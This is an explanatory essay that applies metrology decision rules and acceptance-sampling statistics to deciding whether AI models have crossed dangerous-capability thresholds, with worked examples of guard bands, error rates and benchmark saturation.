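# Measurement uncertainty in decisions about AI capability thresholds

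## Capability thresholds and measurement error

A capability threshold is a level of ability, or of a proxy for ability such as training compute, at which a company policy or a law imposes extra duties on the developer of an AI model. The developer may have to add safeguards, notify a regulator, restrict who can use the model, or stop training until protections are adequate. Developers determine whether a model has reached a threshold mainly by testing it, and tests have errors. Inspectors of water, weights and food have long had to decide what to do about such errors, but the problem is fairly new for AI developers.

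Fixing a threshold in advance settles the response before anyone has a finished model to sell. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives two reasons for doing this. First, protections against biological or cyber misuse can take a lot of money and preparation, so a developer wants warning. Second, without a threshold, a developer makes each safety decision ad hoc, and outsiders have no standard to hold it to.

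A policy could in principle set its threshold on risk itself, as aviation regulators do when they limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but frontier AI lacks aviation's long record of failures. Training compute is much easier to measure but only loosely connected to danger. Capability is in between on both counts. In a brief on developers' safety frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum found that capability thresholds are the most common kind, and it listed how to determine that a model has crossed one as an open question.

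OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still applied in September 2026, sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had earlier assessed that its model Astra might meet this description, and in September 2026 it concluded that Astra did, the first model to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development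 and release while it strengthened and tested protections, and planned to give only a small group of testers the most advanced cyber abilities at first.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, lets large frontier developers choose their own capability thresholds. Its central duty, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarises it, is that these developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which has to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state determines who falls under the law by using proxies, including a training-compute limit for "frontier" models and, as MultiState (2025) notes, a revenue limit of $500 million for "large" developers. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. A developer's legal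 obligations can therefore depend heavily on the tests it uses to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

### From a threshold to a score

Nobody can measure "well-defended real systems" directly, so developers use scores on test tasks instead. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind defines the level of ability at which misuse could occur, then maps it to "some concrete, measurable score" on a suite of dangerous-capability tests. If the model scores lower, the developer can argue that it lacks the ability and needs no mitigations. OpenAI similarly uses "indicative thresholds", which are preset scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal group of company leaders then weighs those scores alongside other evidence.

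Once a score stands in for the threshold, the problem resembles one that metrology, the science of measurement, has worked on for decades. Much of the vocabulary is in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide written by a joint committee, usually cited as JCGM 106, and republished by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). In one of its examples, an environmental rule allows industrial waste water to contain at most 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. The quantity the inspector wants to know, the concentration of mercury, is the measurand. The actual concentration in the water is its true value, and the figure the laboratory reports is the measured value. The error is the difference between the two. Nobody knows its size in a given case, because the inspector sees only the measured value.

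Part of the error is random, meaning that it changes from one measurement to the next and averages out over many repeats. In a test of an AI model, random error comes from which tasks happened to be included and from chance in the model's answers.

The rest of the error is systematic, meaning it pushes every repeat the same way. If a kitchen scale reads 3 grams heavy, the average of a thousand readings will also be 3 grams heavy. If testers use weaker prompts and tools than a determined attacker would, every score comes out too low; OpenAI regards any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". If the model saw the answers during training, the scores come out too high. Astra scored 100% on one public test of exploit-writing, and OpenAI, worried about this kind of contamination, built a new version from recently disclosed flaws. Adding more tasks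 of the same sort reduces only the random error.

The standard uncertainty, written u, quantifies the doubt that remains after a measurement. The inspector cannot know the true value, but can use the evidence to describe its possible values with a probability distribution, typically highest near the best estimate and lower on either side. The standard deviation of that distribution is u. If the distribution is normal, the true value lies within one u of the estimate with a probability of about 68%, and within two u with a probability of about 95%.

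The guide's procedures assume that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic effect it recognises. A small u can therefore accompany a large bias that nobody noticed, which matters a good deal for AI.

### Two ways to be wrong

A model passes when the developer declares it below the threshold, and fails when the developer treats it as at or above the threshold. A false pass is a pass for a model that is truly above the threshold, and a false fail is a fail for a model that is truly below it.

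These plain names are worth keeping because the usual ones, "false positive" and "false negative", have opposite meanings in metrology and AI testing. For an inspector, the positive outcome is that the item meets the requirement, so OIML gives "false positive" as another name for accepting an item that breaks the limit. For people who test AI models for a dangerous ability, the positive outcome is finding it. OpenAI promises tests with high "recall" for whether a system has reached a threshold, meaning tests that catch most of the models that truly have. A model that such a test misses is a false negative in AI usage but a false positive in the metrology guide.

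| What happened | Plain name | In JCGM 106 | In most AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly above the threshold, declared below | False pass | False positive | False negative |
| Truly below the threshold, treated as above | False fail | False negative | False positive |

A reader who carries the definitions from one field into the other will get every error rate backwards.

The two errors also harm different people in different ways. OIML calls the probability of a false pass the consumer's risk, because the buyer who relies on the item often bears the loss, and the probability of a false fail the producer's risk, because the maker cannot sell a good product. This division is less clear for AI models, because a false pass puts a dangerous model into use without the safeguards meant for it and may harm people who were never customers. OpenAI wants its framework to prevent "severe harm", meaning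 harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

A false fail takes up the developer's time and computing power. Astra illustrates the possible burden, although OpenAI considers its verdict on that model correct. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. That was in August, when the company still thought only that Astra might be Critical, and a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security holes. If a model is truly below the threshold,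 such measures add much less safety, and delaying defenders can itself leave someone open to attack.

### Scores near the limit

Metrologists use the term "simple acceptance" for comparing a score directly with a limit, with no allowance for measurement uncertainty. This works well when the score is far from the limit, but close to the limit it can be little better than chance.

Suppose the laboratory in the mercury example has a standard uncertainty of 0.5 nanograms per litre. If the measured value is exactly 10, the bell curve for the true value is centred on the limit, so an inspector has a 50% chance of being wrong whether they pass or fail the water. This is the worst case that OIML gives for simple acceptance. The chance of error falls as the measured value moves away from the limit. At 9.5, one standard uncertainty below the limit, the probability that the water breaks the rule is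 about 16%. At 9.0 it is about 2%.

The same reading can be reassuring or nearly worthless, depending on how many standard uncertainties (u) separate it from the limit. A result of 9.9 from this laboratory leaves a 42% chance that the true value is over the limit, compared with about 2% for the same result from a laboratory with a standard uncertainty of 0.05. All these figures assume a bell-shaped curve and an inspector who knew little about the water beforehand. Setting the pass mark above or below the limit, a practice known as guard banding, makes one of the errors rarer and the other more common.

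How often measurement error leads to a wrong decision depends on how often true values fall near the limit. A factory whose products are nearly all well within tolerance will seldom misjudge one, even with mediocre instruments. AI developers probably cannot count on having such a margin. If each model is somewhat more capable than the last, successive models will eventually cross the threshold, and unless the steps are large, one or two are likely to land close to it.

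In a hypothetical case, a company's policy requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least 50% of a certain class of dangerous tasks. Real policies rarely depend on a single percentage, but using one here makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Testers draw 100 tasks at random from a large pool, and the model solves 44. The tasks are independent, meaning that success or failure on one doesn't affect the chance of solving another.

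The measurand here is the share of the whole pool that the model would solve under the same test conditions, and the measured value is 44%. If the true share is p and the test has n tasks, the measured share varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The true share is unknown, so the testers put the measured one in its place:

u ≈ √(0.44 × 0.56 / 100) ≈ 0.05

That is about 5 percentage points. Using 0.50 instead of 0.44 gives almost the same answer, so the substitution makes little difference. The 5 points cover only the random error from sampling tasks. That error would be larger if the tasks came in clusters, such as ten variations on one software flaw, because a model that can solve one of the ten can probably solve the others. The 5 points also leave out any error from prompts or tools that failed to bring out what the model can do.

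Under simple acceptance the model passes, because its score of 44 is below the limit of 50. But the score is only 6 points under the limit and the standard uncertainty is 5, so a model whose true score is over the limit could plausibly have produced this result by chance. The engineer who wants to ship the model and the official who will have to answer for it could disagree about the same 44 without either making an arithmetic mistake. To settle the matter, the company would have to decide, preferably before running the test, how large a chance of a false pass it will accept. It would also need to judge whether a more determined tester could have got a score of 50 from the same model.

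## Guard bands and decision rules

Before anyone ran the test, metrologists would settle the argument about the 44 by writing down a decision rule, which states how measurement uncertainty will count in accepting or rejecting an item. OIML's guide bases such rules on two limits. The tolerance limit applies to the true value, and for an AI model it is the capability threshold. The acceptance limit applies to the measured value and is the score at which the verdict changes from pass to fail.

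The two limits need not be the same number. The interval between them is the guard band, and its width w is

w = T − A

where T is the threshold and A is the acceptance limit. Laboratories usually set the width as a multiple r of the expanded uncertainty U, which is twice the standard uncertainty:

w = rU, where U = 2u

If r is zero, the limits coincide and the inspector is using simple acceptance. A positive r puts the acceptance limit on the safe side of the threshold, which is called guarded acceptance, and a negative r puts it on the far side, which is called guarded rejection. These directions apply to an upper limit, like the one on mercury, and reverse for a lower limit, such as the minimum bursting strength of a drinks can.

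### Simple acceptance

Simple acceptance is also called "shared risk", because the producer and the user of an item agree to share the consequences of wrong decisions. Greenwood, Bosnjakovic and colleagues (2021), in *GUM-LPU uncertainty evaluation*, warn that the name can mislead. A reading exactly on a single limit splits the risk evenly. But if an item must lie between two limits and the measurement is poor, the true value could be beyond either limit, so the chance of a false pass can exceed half.

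In legal metrology, which covers measurements with legal force such as those of shop scales, inspectors have normally used simple acceptance only when U is at most a third of the error the rules permit. One of OIML's examples is a grocery scale that must read within 0.5 grams of the truth when it weighs a standard kilogram. Inspectors could use simple acceptance for this scale only if U was no more than about 0.17 grams. A reading exactly on the limit would still leave about even odds that the scale's true error exceeds it, but the condition restricts serious doubt to readings close to the limit.

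UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation service for laboratories, says in *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024) that simple acceptance counts as a decision rule only if it includes a limit on measurement uncertainty. Without such a limit, there is no agreed maximum risk of a wrong decision, and UKAS considers the resulting verdict "worthless". One of its sample rules passes a vehicle if its measured weight is below 2,200 kilograms and the measurement uncertainty, U, is at most 100 kilograms, and fails it otherwise.

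A capability threshold has no permitted error, so a developer couldn't set the cap on U at a third of it and would have to choose a cap directly. The 100-task test has a U of about 10 percentage points. If the company required a U of at most 5 points before trusting a direct comparison, it would need about 400 tasks, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Under a rule like the one for vehicles, the score of 44 would fail because the test is too imprecise, even though the score is below the threshold of 50.

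### Guarded acceptance

Guarded acceptance deals with readings close to the limit by refusing to pass them.

The calculation uses the conformance probability, which is the probability, given the evidence, that the true value is on the permitted side of the threshold. For a measured value y and a normal distribution, it is

p = Φ((T − y)/u)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. Suppose the laboratory makes the common choice of r = 1, so that the guard band is 2u wide. The riskiest result that can still pass is one exactly at the acceptance limit, where y = T − 2u. The fraction inside the brackets is then 2, and Φ(2) is 0.977, so the chance of a false pass is 2.3%. Any lower reading leaves a smaller chance. The mercury laboratory, with its u of 0.5, would pass water measured at 9.0 nanograms per litre or less, rather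 than 10.

A laboratory can also choose the risk it will tolerate and calculate the guard band from that. It finds the point on the standard normal curve that leaves that risk in the upper tail, and multiplies it by u. The guard band is about 1.65u for a 5% risk and 2.58u for a 0.5% risk. ILAC, the global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, lists several such widths in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019). The widest is three times U, or 6u, which keeps the chance of a false pass under one in a million. Each of these probabilities is for a single item, not an average over everything a factory makes.

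The usual default in manufacturing became slightly less strict in 2017. It is set by ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), better known as ISO 14253-1, which covers checks on the dimensions of manufactured parts and on the instruments that measure them. The default guard band had been the full 2u, and OIML's 2012 guide still describes it that way. The 2017 edition, which ISO has since reviewed and confirmed, replaced the fixed width with a conformance probability of 95%. Shakarji and Phillips (2015), in *Understanding the ramifications of important proposed changes to decision rules*, analyzed the proposed change and found that in most cases the new guard band would be 82.5% as wide as the old one, or about 1.65u. For a single limit, this raised the largest possible chance of a false pass from 2.3% to 5%.

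ISO made the change to keep the maximum risk constant. When a part has to lie between two limits, the risk with a guard band of 2u depends on how far apart the limits are compared with the uncertainty. A fixed probability keeps the maximum risk the same by letting the width of the guard band vary.

Some rules combine a guard band with a cap on uncertainty. Greenwood and colleagues describe one for the precision weights that laboratories use to check balances. A 2-kilogram weight in one high-accuracy class may be off by at most 3 milligrams. The laboratory must measure it with a U of no more than 1 milligram and subtract U from the permitted error. If U is 1 milligram, the laboratory can pass only weights that measure within 2 milligrams of 2 kilograms.

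### Guarded rejection

Sometimes an authority most wants to avoid a false fail, for example because it would mean punishing someone who had done nothing wrong. The authority then sets the acceptance limit beyond the threshold, so that an item fails only if there is clear evidence against it.

OIML's first example is a speed trap. A police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% of the measured speed, the limit is 100 km/h, and the police want to be at least 99.9% sure that a driver who gets a ticket was really over it. In a normal distribution, 99.9% of the probability lies above a point 3.09 standard deviations below the mean. The measured speed v therefore has to exceed 100 by 3.09 times its own uncertainty:

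v − 100 = 3.09 × 0.02v, which gives v = 100 / (1 − 0.0618) ≈ 107 km/h

The police issue tickets only for measured speeds of about 107 or more. A driver measured at 104 gets no ticket, even though there is about a 97% chance that the driver was speeding.

The second example is about nandrolone, an anabolic steroid that regulators ban as a growth promoter in farm animals. Some animals produce it naturally, so the threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre rather than zero. A laboratory treats a sample as suspect only if it is at least 95% sure that the true concentration is above the threshold. To find the measurement uncertainty, the laboratory adds a known amount of the steroid, close to the threshold, to ten clean samples and measures them. The results have a standard deviation of 0.20 micrograms per litre.

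With only ten samples, the laboratory has an imprecise estimate of its uncertainty, so it uses Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution and requires a multiplier of 1.83 instead of 1.65. The guard band is 1.83 × 0.20 = 0.37, and a sample becomes suspect at 2.37. If the laboratory knew its uncertainty exactly, the threshold would be 2.33.

The authority has to be much surer before issuing a speeding ticket than before flagging a sample as suspect, probably because a ticket can end in court, while a suspect sample only goes on to a confirmation test.

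A developer that adds safeguards only once tests clearly show that a model is over the threshold is using guarded rejection, even if it has no written rule. In effect, it gives the model the benefit of the doubt, as the police do with a driver. Whether the developer deserves the same benefit as the driver depends on who should bear the burden of uncertainty, which calculating u cannot settle.

### Three verdicts on one score

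The company in the example had a threshold of 50%, a test of 100 tasks, and a u of about 5 points. Taking u as 5 throughout, the guard band at a confidence level of 95% is 1.65 × 5, or about 8 points. The acceptance limit is therefore just under 42 for guarded acceptance and just over 58 for guarded rejection. Since scores are whole numbers, the three rules give the following results.

| Rule | Highest score that passes | Chance that this pass is false | Lowest score that fails | Chance that this fail is false |
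|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 49 | 42.1% | 50 | 50.0% |
| Guarded acceptance at 95% | 41 | 3.6% | 42 | 94.5% |
| Guarded rejection at 95% | 58 | 94.5% | 59 | 3.6% |

The model that scored 44 passes under simple acceptance but fails under guarded acceptance, which requires a score of 41 or lower. It passes easily under guarded rejection, because the company would not call a model over the limit until it scored about 59. The probability that this model is truly below the threshold is about 88% in all three cases, and the rules differ only in how the company handles the 12% chance that it is not.

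Both guarded rules give odd results near the edges of their guard bands. Under guarded acceptance, a model that scored 42 would get the full set of safeguards even though it was very probably below the threshold. A model that scored 58 would go without them under guarded rejection, even though the odds were about 17 to 1 that it was above the threshold. If a company finds one of these results absurd, that is some evidence of which error it minds more.

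The guard band shrinks as the test gets more precise. With 400 tasks, u would be 2.5 points and the guard band about 4, so a model that again solved 44% would pass under guarded acceptance. That rule gives a developer a reason to pay for a larger test. Guarded rejection can remove that reason, because a noisier test raises the score at which a model fails. With 25 tasks, that score would be about 67%. The World Anti-Doping Agency avoids a similar problem by fixing one guard band for every laboratory, so an athlete doesn't get a wider margin when a laboratory's methods are less precise. According to ILAC, the agency calculates this guard band from the largest uncertainty it accepts.

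The 17 scores from 42 to 58 form what ISO calls an uncertainty zone, where the measurement cannot establish whether an item meets the requirement. Under ISO's default rules, an item with a result in this zone is rejected if the aim is to verify that it conforms, and accepted if the aim is to verify that it does not conform.

A rule can also have more than two outcomes. ILAC describes one that adds "conditional pass" and "conditional fail" for results within one guard band of the limit. If the guard band were the full U of 10 points, the result of 44 would be a conditional pass. This is more informative than a "pass", but somebody still has to decide what a conditional pass permits. UKAS gives a more definite sample rule for a pressure that may not exceed 120 kilopascals. An accurate enough reading of 120 or less is a pass, a reading over 130 is a fail, and anything else leads to a retest.

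An AI developer could treat borderline scores the same way and run a larger test with fresh tasks. It would need to say in advance how many retests it would allow and how it would combine the results. Otherwise, it could keep retesting a model just above the threshold until the model passed by luck.

### Writing the rule down

Since the same measurement can pass under one guard band and fail under another, ILAC expects a laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before the measurement. For accredited laboratories, this is a formal duty under the main international standard, ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), usually cited as ISO/IEC 17025. When a customer asks for a pass or fail verdict, the laboratory must define the rule clearly and, unless the specification already contains one, get the customer's agreement to it.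 The laboratory must also document the rule, taking into account the risks of false acceptance and false rejection, and identify it in the report with the verdict.

Customers sometimes ask a laboratory to ignore uncertainty, and UKAS uses an example to show how the laboratory should respond. A customer wants to know whether a thread will hold a load of 10 newtons, and points out that the test standard doesn't mention uncertainty. The laboratory replies that its accreditation doesn't allow it to report a verdict that ignores uncertainty, but offers to apply 10.1 newtons with an expanded uncertainty (U) of at most 0.1 newtons. If the thread holds, the chance that the true load was below 10 newtons is only 2.3%. The customer, who had assumed that an accredited laboratory would measure accurately enough, accepts.

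In UKAS's view, a test standard has to specify how its method takes uncertainty into account, for instance by giving the largest expanded uncertainty (U) it allows. A statement that the method does so is not enough. A safety framework that calls for a "conservative" reading of test results without giving a number or procedure would fall short in the same way.

These duties apply only to laboratories that want accreditation. A developer that tests its own models without seeking accreditation could still adopt most of them with little effort by publishing the acceptance limit next to the threshold, stating the confidence level, and reporting u with every score.

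The confidence level itself must be chosen, because testers cannot discover it. Phillips and Krystek (2014), in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis*, treat evaluating uncertainty as a technical activity and selecting a decision rule as a business decision that involves costs. OIML calls choices of limits "business or policy decisions" and leaves their general treatment outside its guide. For a dangerous AI capability, "policy" seems the better word, because much of the harm from a false pass would fall on people outside the business.

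### What the guide assumes

This arithmetic depends on conditions that OIML sets out in the guide's introduction and scope. Three of them hold for a bottle of waste water but are doubtful for an AI model.

One assumption in the guide is that a single scalar quantity, meaning one number on one scale, distinguishes the item. Mercury concentration is such a number. The ability to attack well-defended computer systems probably isn't, since it draws on several skills that can improve at different rates, and developers usually have several test scores to reconcile. The guide says its concepts should extend to sets of measurements, but it gives procedures only for one.

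Another assumption is that the quantity is defined in enough detail to have an essentially unique true value. This more or less holds in the 100-task example, because the pool of tasks and the test conditions are fixed. Company policies define their thresholds much more loosely. Two competent teams could build different pools of tasks that both fit the same description of a Critical model, and measure two different "true" values, each with a small uncertainty u.

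Some capability judgements may not be measurements in this sense. UKAS gives the example of an inspector who looks at an artificially aged textile and classifies the fading as none, mild, moderate, strong or total. UKAS considers it meaningless to calculate an uncertainty for "moderate". Instead, the laboratory controls the conditions it can measure, such as temperature and soaking time, and checks the inspector against reference samples. It reports the classification along with the fact that the inspector misclassifies fewer than 0.5% of samples in a proficiency test. Company leaders who weigh mixed evidence and declare a model High or Critical are doing something closer to this than to measuring mercury. But to copy the laboratory's method, the company would need reference models whose correct classification was already known, and these hardly exist for a level of danger that few or no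 models have reached.

The remaining assumption is that testers have corrected for recognised systematic effects. A guard band covers only the uncertainty that testers have included in u, so it does not reliably protect against a bias they left out. Suppose that weak prompting lowered the example model's score by 8 points and nobody noticed. A score of 41 would pass under guarded acceptance, and the company would put the chance of a false pass at 3.6%. Adding back the missing 8 points would raise the estimate to 49 and the chance of a false pass to 42%.

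## Designing a test by its error rates

So far the example company has taken its test as given and fitted a guard band to it. In acceptance sampling, which factories use to judge a delivery without checking every piece, the inspector instead starts by deciding how often each kind of error may happen, then works out how large the test must be and where to put the pass mark.

The method comes from Bell Laboratories, where Harold Dodge worked in quality assurance from 1917 to 1958, according to the American Society for Quality. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) describes the basic procedure. An inspector draws a random sample of n pieces from a delivery, known as a lot, and counts the defective ones. If the count is no higher than the acceptance number, c, the lot passes. Otherwise, the inspector checks every remaining piece.

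To find the sample size n and the maximum number of defects c, the buyer sets the defect rate at which a lot becomes unsatisfactory and the highest tolerable chance of accepting a lot at that rate. In the paper's worked example, a lot has 1,000 pieces, the limit is 5% defective, and the buyer tolerates a 10% risk. The resulting plan is to sample 130 pieces and accept the lot if at most 3 are defective. Lots worse than the limit are even less likely to pass, while a lot with 1% defective, the usual quality in the example, passes about 96% of the time.

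Buyers would prefer a guarantee that few of the lots they receive are bad, but that depends on how many bad lots the producer sends, which can change. Dodge and Romig therefore guaranteed only that a lot with a specified share of defective items would have at most a 10% chance of passing. An AI developer could make the same kind of guarantee about a test before training the model.

Sampling plans that give the buyer equal protection can differ widely in how often they reject good lots. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, compared seven plans that all had a 10% chance of accepting a lot that was 3% defective. The plan with the smallest sample, 75 items with no defects allowed, failed 29% of lots of ordinary quality. A plan with a sample of 170 and two defects allowed failed 4% of them. A developer that publishes a false-pass rate without the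 matching false-fail rate therefore leaves out how often its test fails models that should pass.

### The operating characteristic curve

In a test of an AI model, the model takes the place of the lot and the tasks take the place of the pieces. Each dangerous task that the model solves counts as a defect. The example company has n = 100, and guarded acceptance gave it c = 41, the highest score that still passes. If the model would truly solve a share p of the whole pool, its chance of passing is

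P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to k = c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of n. Each term is the chance that the model solves exactly k tasks. The graph of P(pass) against p is the operating characteristic curve. For an ideal test, it would stay at 100% up to the threshold and then drop straight to zero. The table shows how far the company's test is from that, alongside two larger tests with about the same false-pass rate at the threshold.

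| True share of tasks solved | 100 tasks, c = 41 | 268 tasks, c = 120 | 1,000 tasks, c = 473 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 35% | 91% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 62% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 45% | 24% | 50% | 93% |
| 50% (the threshold) | 4% | 5% | 5% |

The 100-task test rarely passes models at the threshold, but it also fails 38% of models whose true rate is 40%, 10 points below the threshold. A model's true rate must be about 34% or lower for it to pass at least 95% of the time.

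The 4% in the bottom row is the probability that a model exactly at the threshold would score 41 or lower. It differs from the 3.6% calculated earlier, which is the probability that a model with a score of 41 is above the threshold.

Changing c shifts the curve sideways, but only a larger n makes it steeper. The width of the sloping part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), a paper about factory processes, confirmed this scaling by simulation. The curves for different sample sizes nearly coincided when plotted against the distance from the threshold multiplied by √n.

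### The indifference zone

Designers usually fix the curve at two points. The buyer wants lots at the acceptable quality level to pass nearly every time and lots at the limiting quality to pass rarely. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, the customary choices are a 5% chance of failing at the acceptable level and a 10% chance of passing at the limiting one.

ISO has a standard based on each point. *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO 2859-1, 2026) uses the acceptable level, which it calls the acceptance quality limit. It is meant for a continuing series of lots from one producer and one production process. Inspectors switch to a stricter plan if quality deteriorates and may inspect less if it stays good. The standard relies partly on what ISO calls "the economic and psychological pressure of lot non-acceptance" to keep the producer's average quality up.

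For an isolated lot, inspectors can use ISO 2859-2, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), which is based on the limiting quality. In one example, a furniture maker buys screws in packages of ten and sets the limiting quality at 3.15% faulty packages. For a lot of 1,250 packages, the plan is to inspect 125 and accept the lot if at most one is faulty. A lot at the limiting quality has about a 9% chance of passing. But the supplier can be 95% sure of passing only if no more than about 0.3% of the packages are faulty, a tenth of the limit.

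A new AI model is more like an isolated lot than a lot in a continuing series. Developers intend each model to differ from the last, usually by being more capable, so a run of passes by earlier models is a poor reason to test the next one less.

The example company can use the same two-point design. Its limiting quality is the threshold, 50%. Suppose it chooses 40% as the level at which a model should nearly always pass, and allows a 5% error at each point. The normal approximation gives

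n ≈ [1.645 × (√(0.4 × 0.6) + √(0.5 × 0.5)) / (0.5 − 0.4)]² ≈ 265

where 1.645 is the same multiplier for a 5% risk as in the guard band. Because scores are whole numbers, the smallest test that meets both conditions has 268 tasks and c = 120, the middle plan in the table.

The range between 40% and 50% is the indifference zone, in which the company has promised neither a pass nor a fail. A model at 45% passes this test about half the time. Every plan based on a sample has such a zone, because two models with nearly the same ability produce nearly the same scores, so no pass mark can give one a 95% chance of passing and the other a 5% chance. The company can narrow the zone, but the number of tasks needed rises with the inverse square of the zone's width. Separating 45% from 50% takes about 1,080 tasks, and 49% from 50% about 27,000.

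The zone's position matters. The company has put it entirely below the threshold, so any model in it is safe and an unlucky result can only be a false fail. If the zone ran from 50% to 60%, models above the threshold would routinely pass, and the company could still truthfully advertise "5% error on each side". *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* makes the general point that ignoring the distance between the two design points leads to a flawed perception of risk.

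Low thresholds need particular care. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that succeeds 10% of the time at writing code that spreads through a network and causes damage. If testers allow no successes, they need 29 independent attempts to keep the chance of wrongly passing this system below 5%. That plan would also fail a model with a true success rate of 2% about 44% of the time. With 61 attempts and two successes allowed, the false-pass rate stays about the same, but the 2% model fails only 12% of the time.

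The customary error rates of 5% and 10% are only conventions. Hald (1978), in *On the statistical theory of sampling inspection by attributes*, objected to fixing the two risks regardless of lot size. The equivalent for AI would be using the same error rates for a model that a dozen researchers will use and one that millions of people will use.

All these error rates are for a single test. A model exactly at the threshold has a 4% chance of passing the 100-task test once, but about a 20% chance of passing at least one of five such tests with fresh tasks. ISO 2859-2 allows a producer to resubmit a failed lot only if all parties agree and the buyer is satisfied that the lot now has few enough defects, for instance because the producer has reworked it, so an unchanged model would not qualify.

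### Tests that are too easy or too hard

In the calculations so far, the threshold was a share of the task pool. Real thresholds describe an ability in the world, and a score is useful only if it changes noticeably when that ability changes. A benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks, can measure ability only within a limited range. If the tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a model, repeating the test does not help.

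Item response theory, a branch of statistics that came out of educational testing, makes this precise. In its simplest form, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Suppose the threshold is at θ = 0, and the developer wants the test to pass a model one unit below it. The table compares three 100-task tests, each with the most lenient pass mark that keeps the false-pass rate at the threshold under 5%.

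| Difficulty of the tasks | Model at the threshold solves | Model one unit below solves | Highest score that passes | Chance that the lower model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the threshold | 50% | 27% | 41 | over 99% |
| Four units too easy | 98% | 95% | 95 | 52% |
| Four units too hard | 2% | 1% | none | none |

On the matched test, a one-unit difference in ability changes the score by 23 points, and the test separates the two models almost perfectly. On the easy test, the same difference changes the score by only 3 points near the threshold, so the safer model is about as likely to fail as to pass. The hard test is worse because a model at the threshold has a 16% chance of solving nothing, so even a score of zero is too weak to support a pass. If every model tested scores zero, that may show only that the tasks were too hard for all of them.

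The easy test still works for weak models. A model four units below the threshold would solve about half the tasks and pass easily. Problems start when models improve enough to saturate the test. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and their scores are too close to distinguish statistically. They compared the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the statistical error in that gap, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks.

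Akhtar and colleagues also found less saturation in benchmarks with more items, though part of that result comes from how they measured saturation, since the statistical error in their index shrinks as the test grows. Adding items to an old test does help in principle, but if the items are too easy, the number needed soon becomes impractical. To separate the two models in the table with 5% error on each side, the developer would need about 50 matched tasks, about 380 that were four units too easy, or about 20,000 that were eight units too easy. With the 20,000 tasks, the verdict would depend on whether the model missed one task in 3,000 or one in 1,100.

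At that point a few wrong answer keys would outweigh the difference in ability. Of the 60 benchmarks, 40 had documented quality problems, including mislabelled answers and test items that had leaked into training data. A saturated benchmark therefore cannot support a pass in practice, and the developer needs harder tasks rather than more items of the same kind.

Saturation matters for a threshold decision only if the threshold lies at or beyond the top of the benchmark's range. A benchmark that cannot rank the five best models because all five are far above the threshold can still show that they have crossed it. Gekker and colleagues advise testers to aim tasks at the critical level and a margin around it, and to include some easier ones to show progress towards it. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over a wider range leaves fewer near the threshold, where they matter most for the decision.

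The way a model solves easy tasks may still give some information about its ability. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups used only transcripts of correctly solved, saturated tasks to predict performance on harder ones. The best method, in which an AI judge compared pairs of transcripts, had about a fifth of the squared error of a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of earlier ones.

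But when the researchers applied the method to the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering, it greatly underestimated their mathematical ability. Underestimates produce false passes, and this one happened when a new kind of model arrived, which is when a developer most needs the warning.

### Where the factory comparison fails

Dodge and Romig's error rates assume that the pieces in a lot were produced under the same essential conditions and that the inspector chooses the sample at random, for example by drawing numbered chips from a mixing bowl. The 1941 tables also assume that the inspector never overlooks a defect, but testers can easily miss an ability that a model has.

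Experts write AI test tasks or choose them from existing competitions, often because they are convenient to run and score, so the tasks are not a random sample of all possible cyberattacks. Gekker and colleagues ask how to verify that a suite has enough similar challenges that a model which fails them all would probably fail to find other flaws of the same type. They offer guidelines on coverage and overlap but don't give a number.

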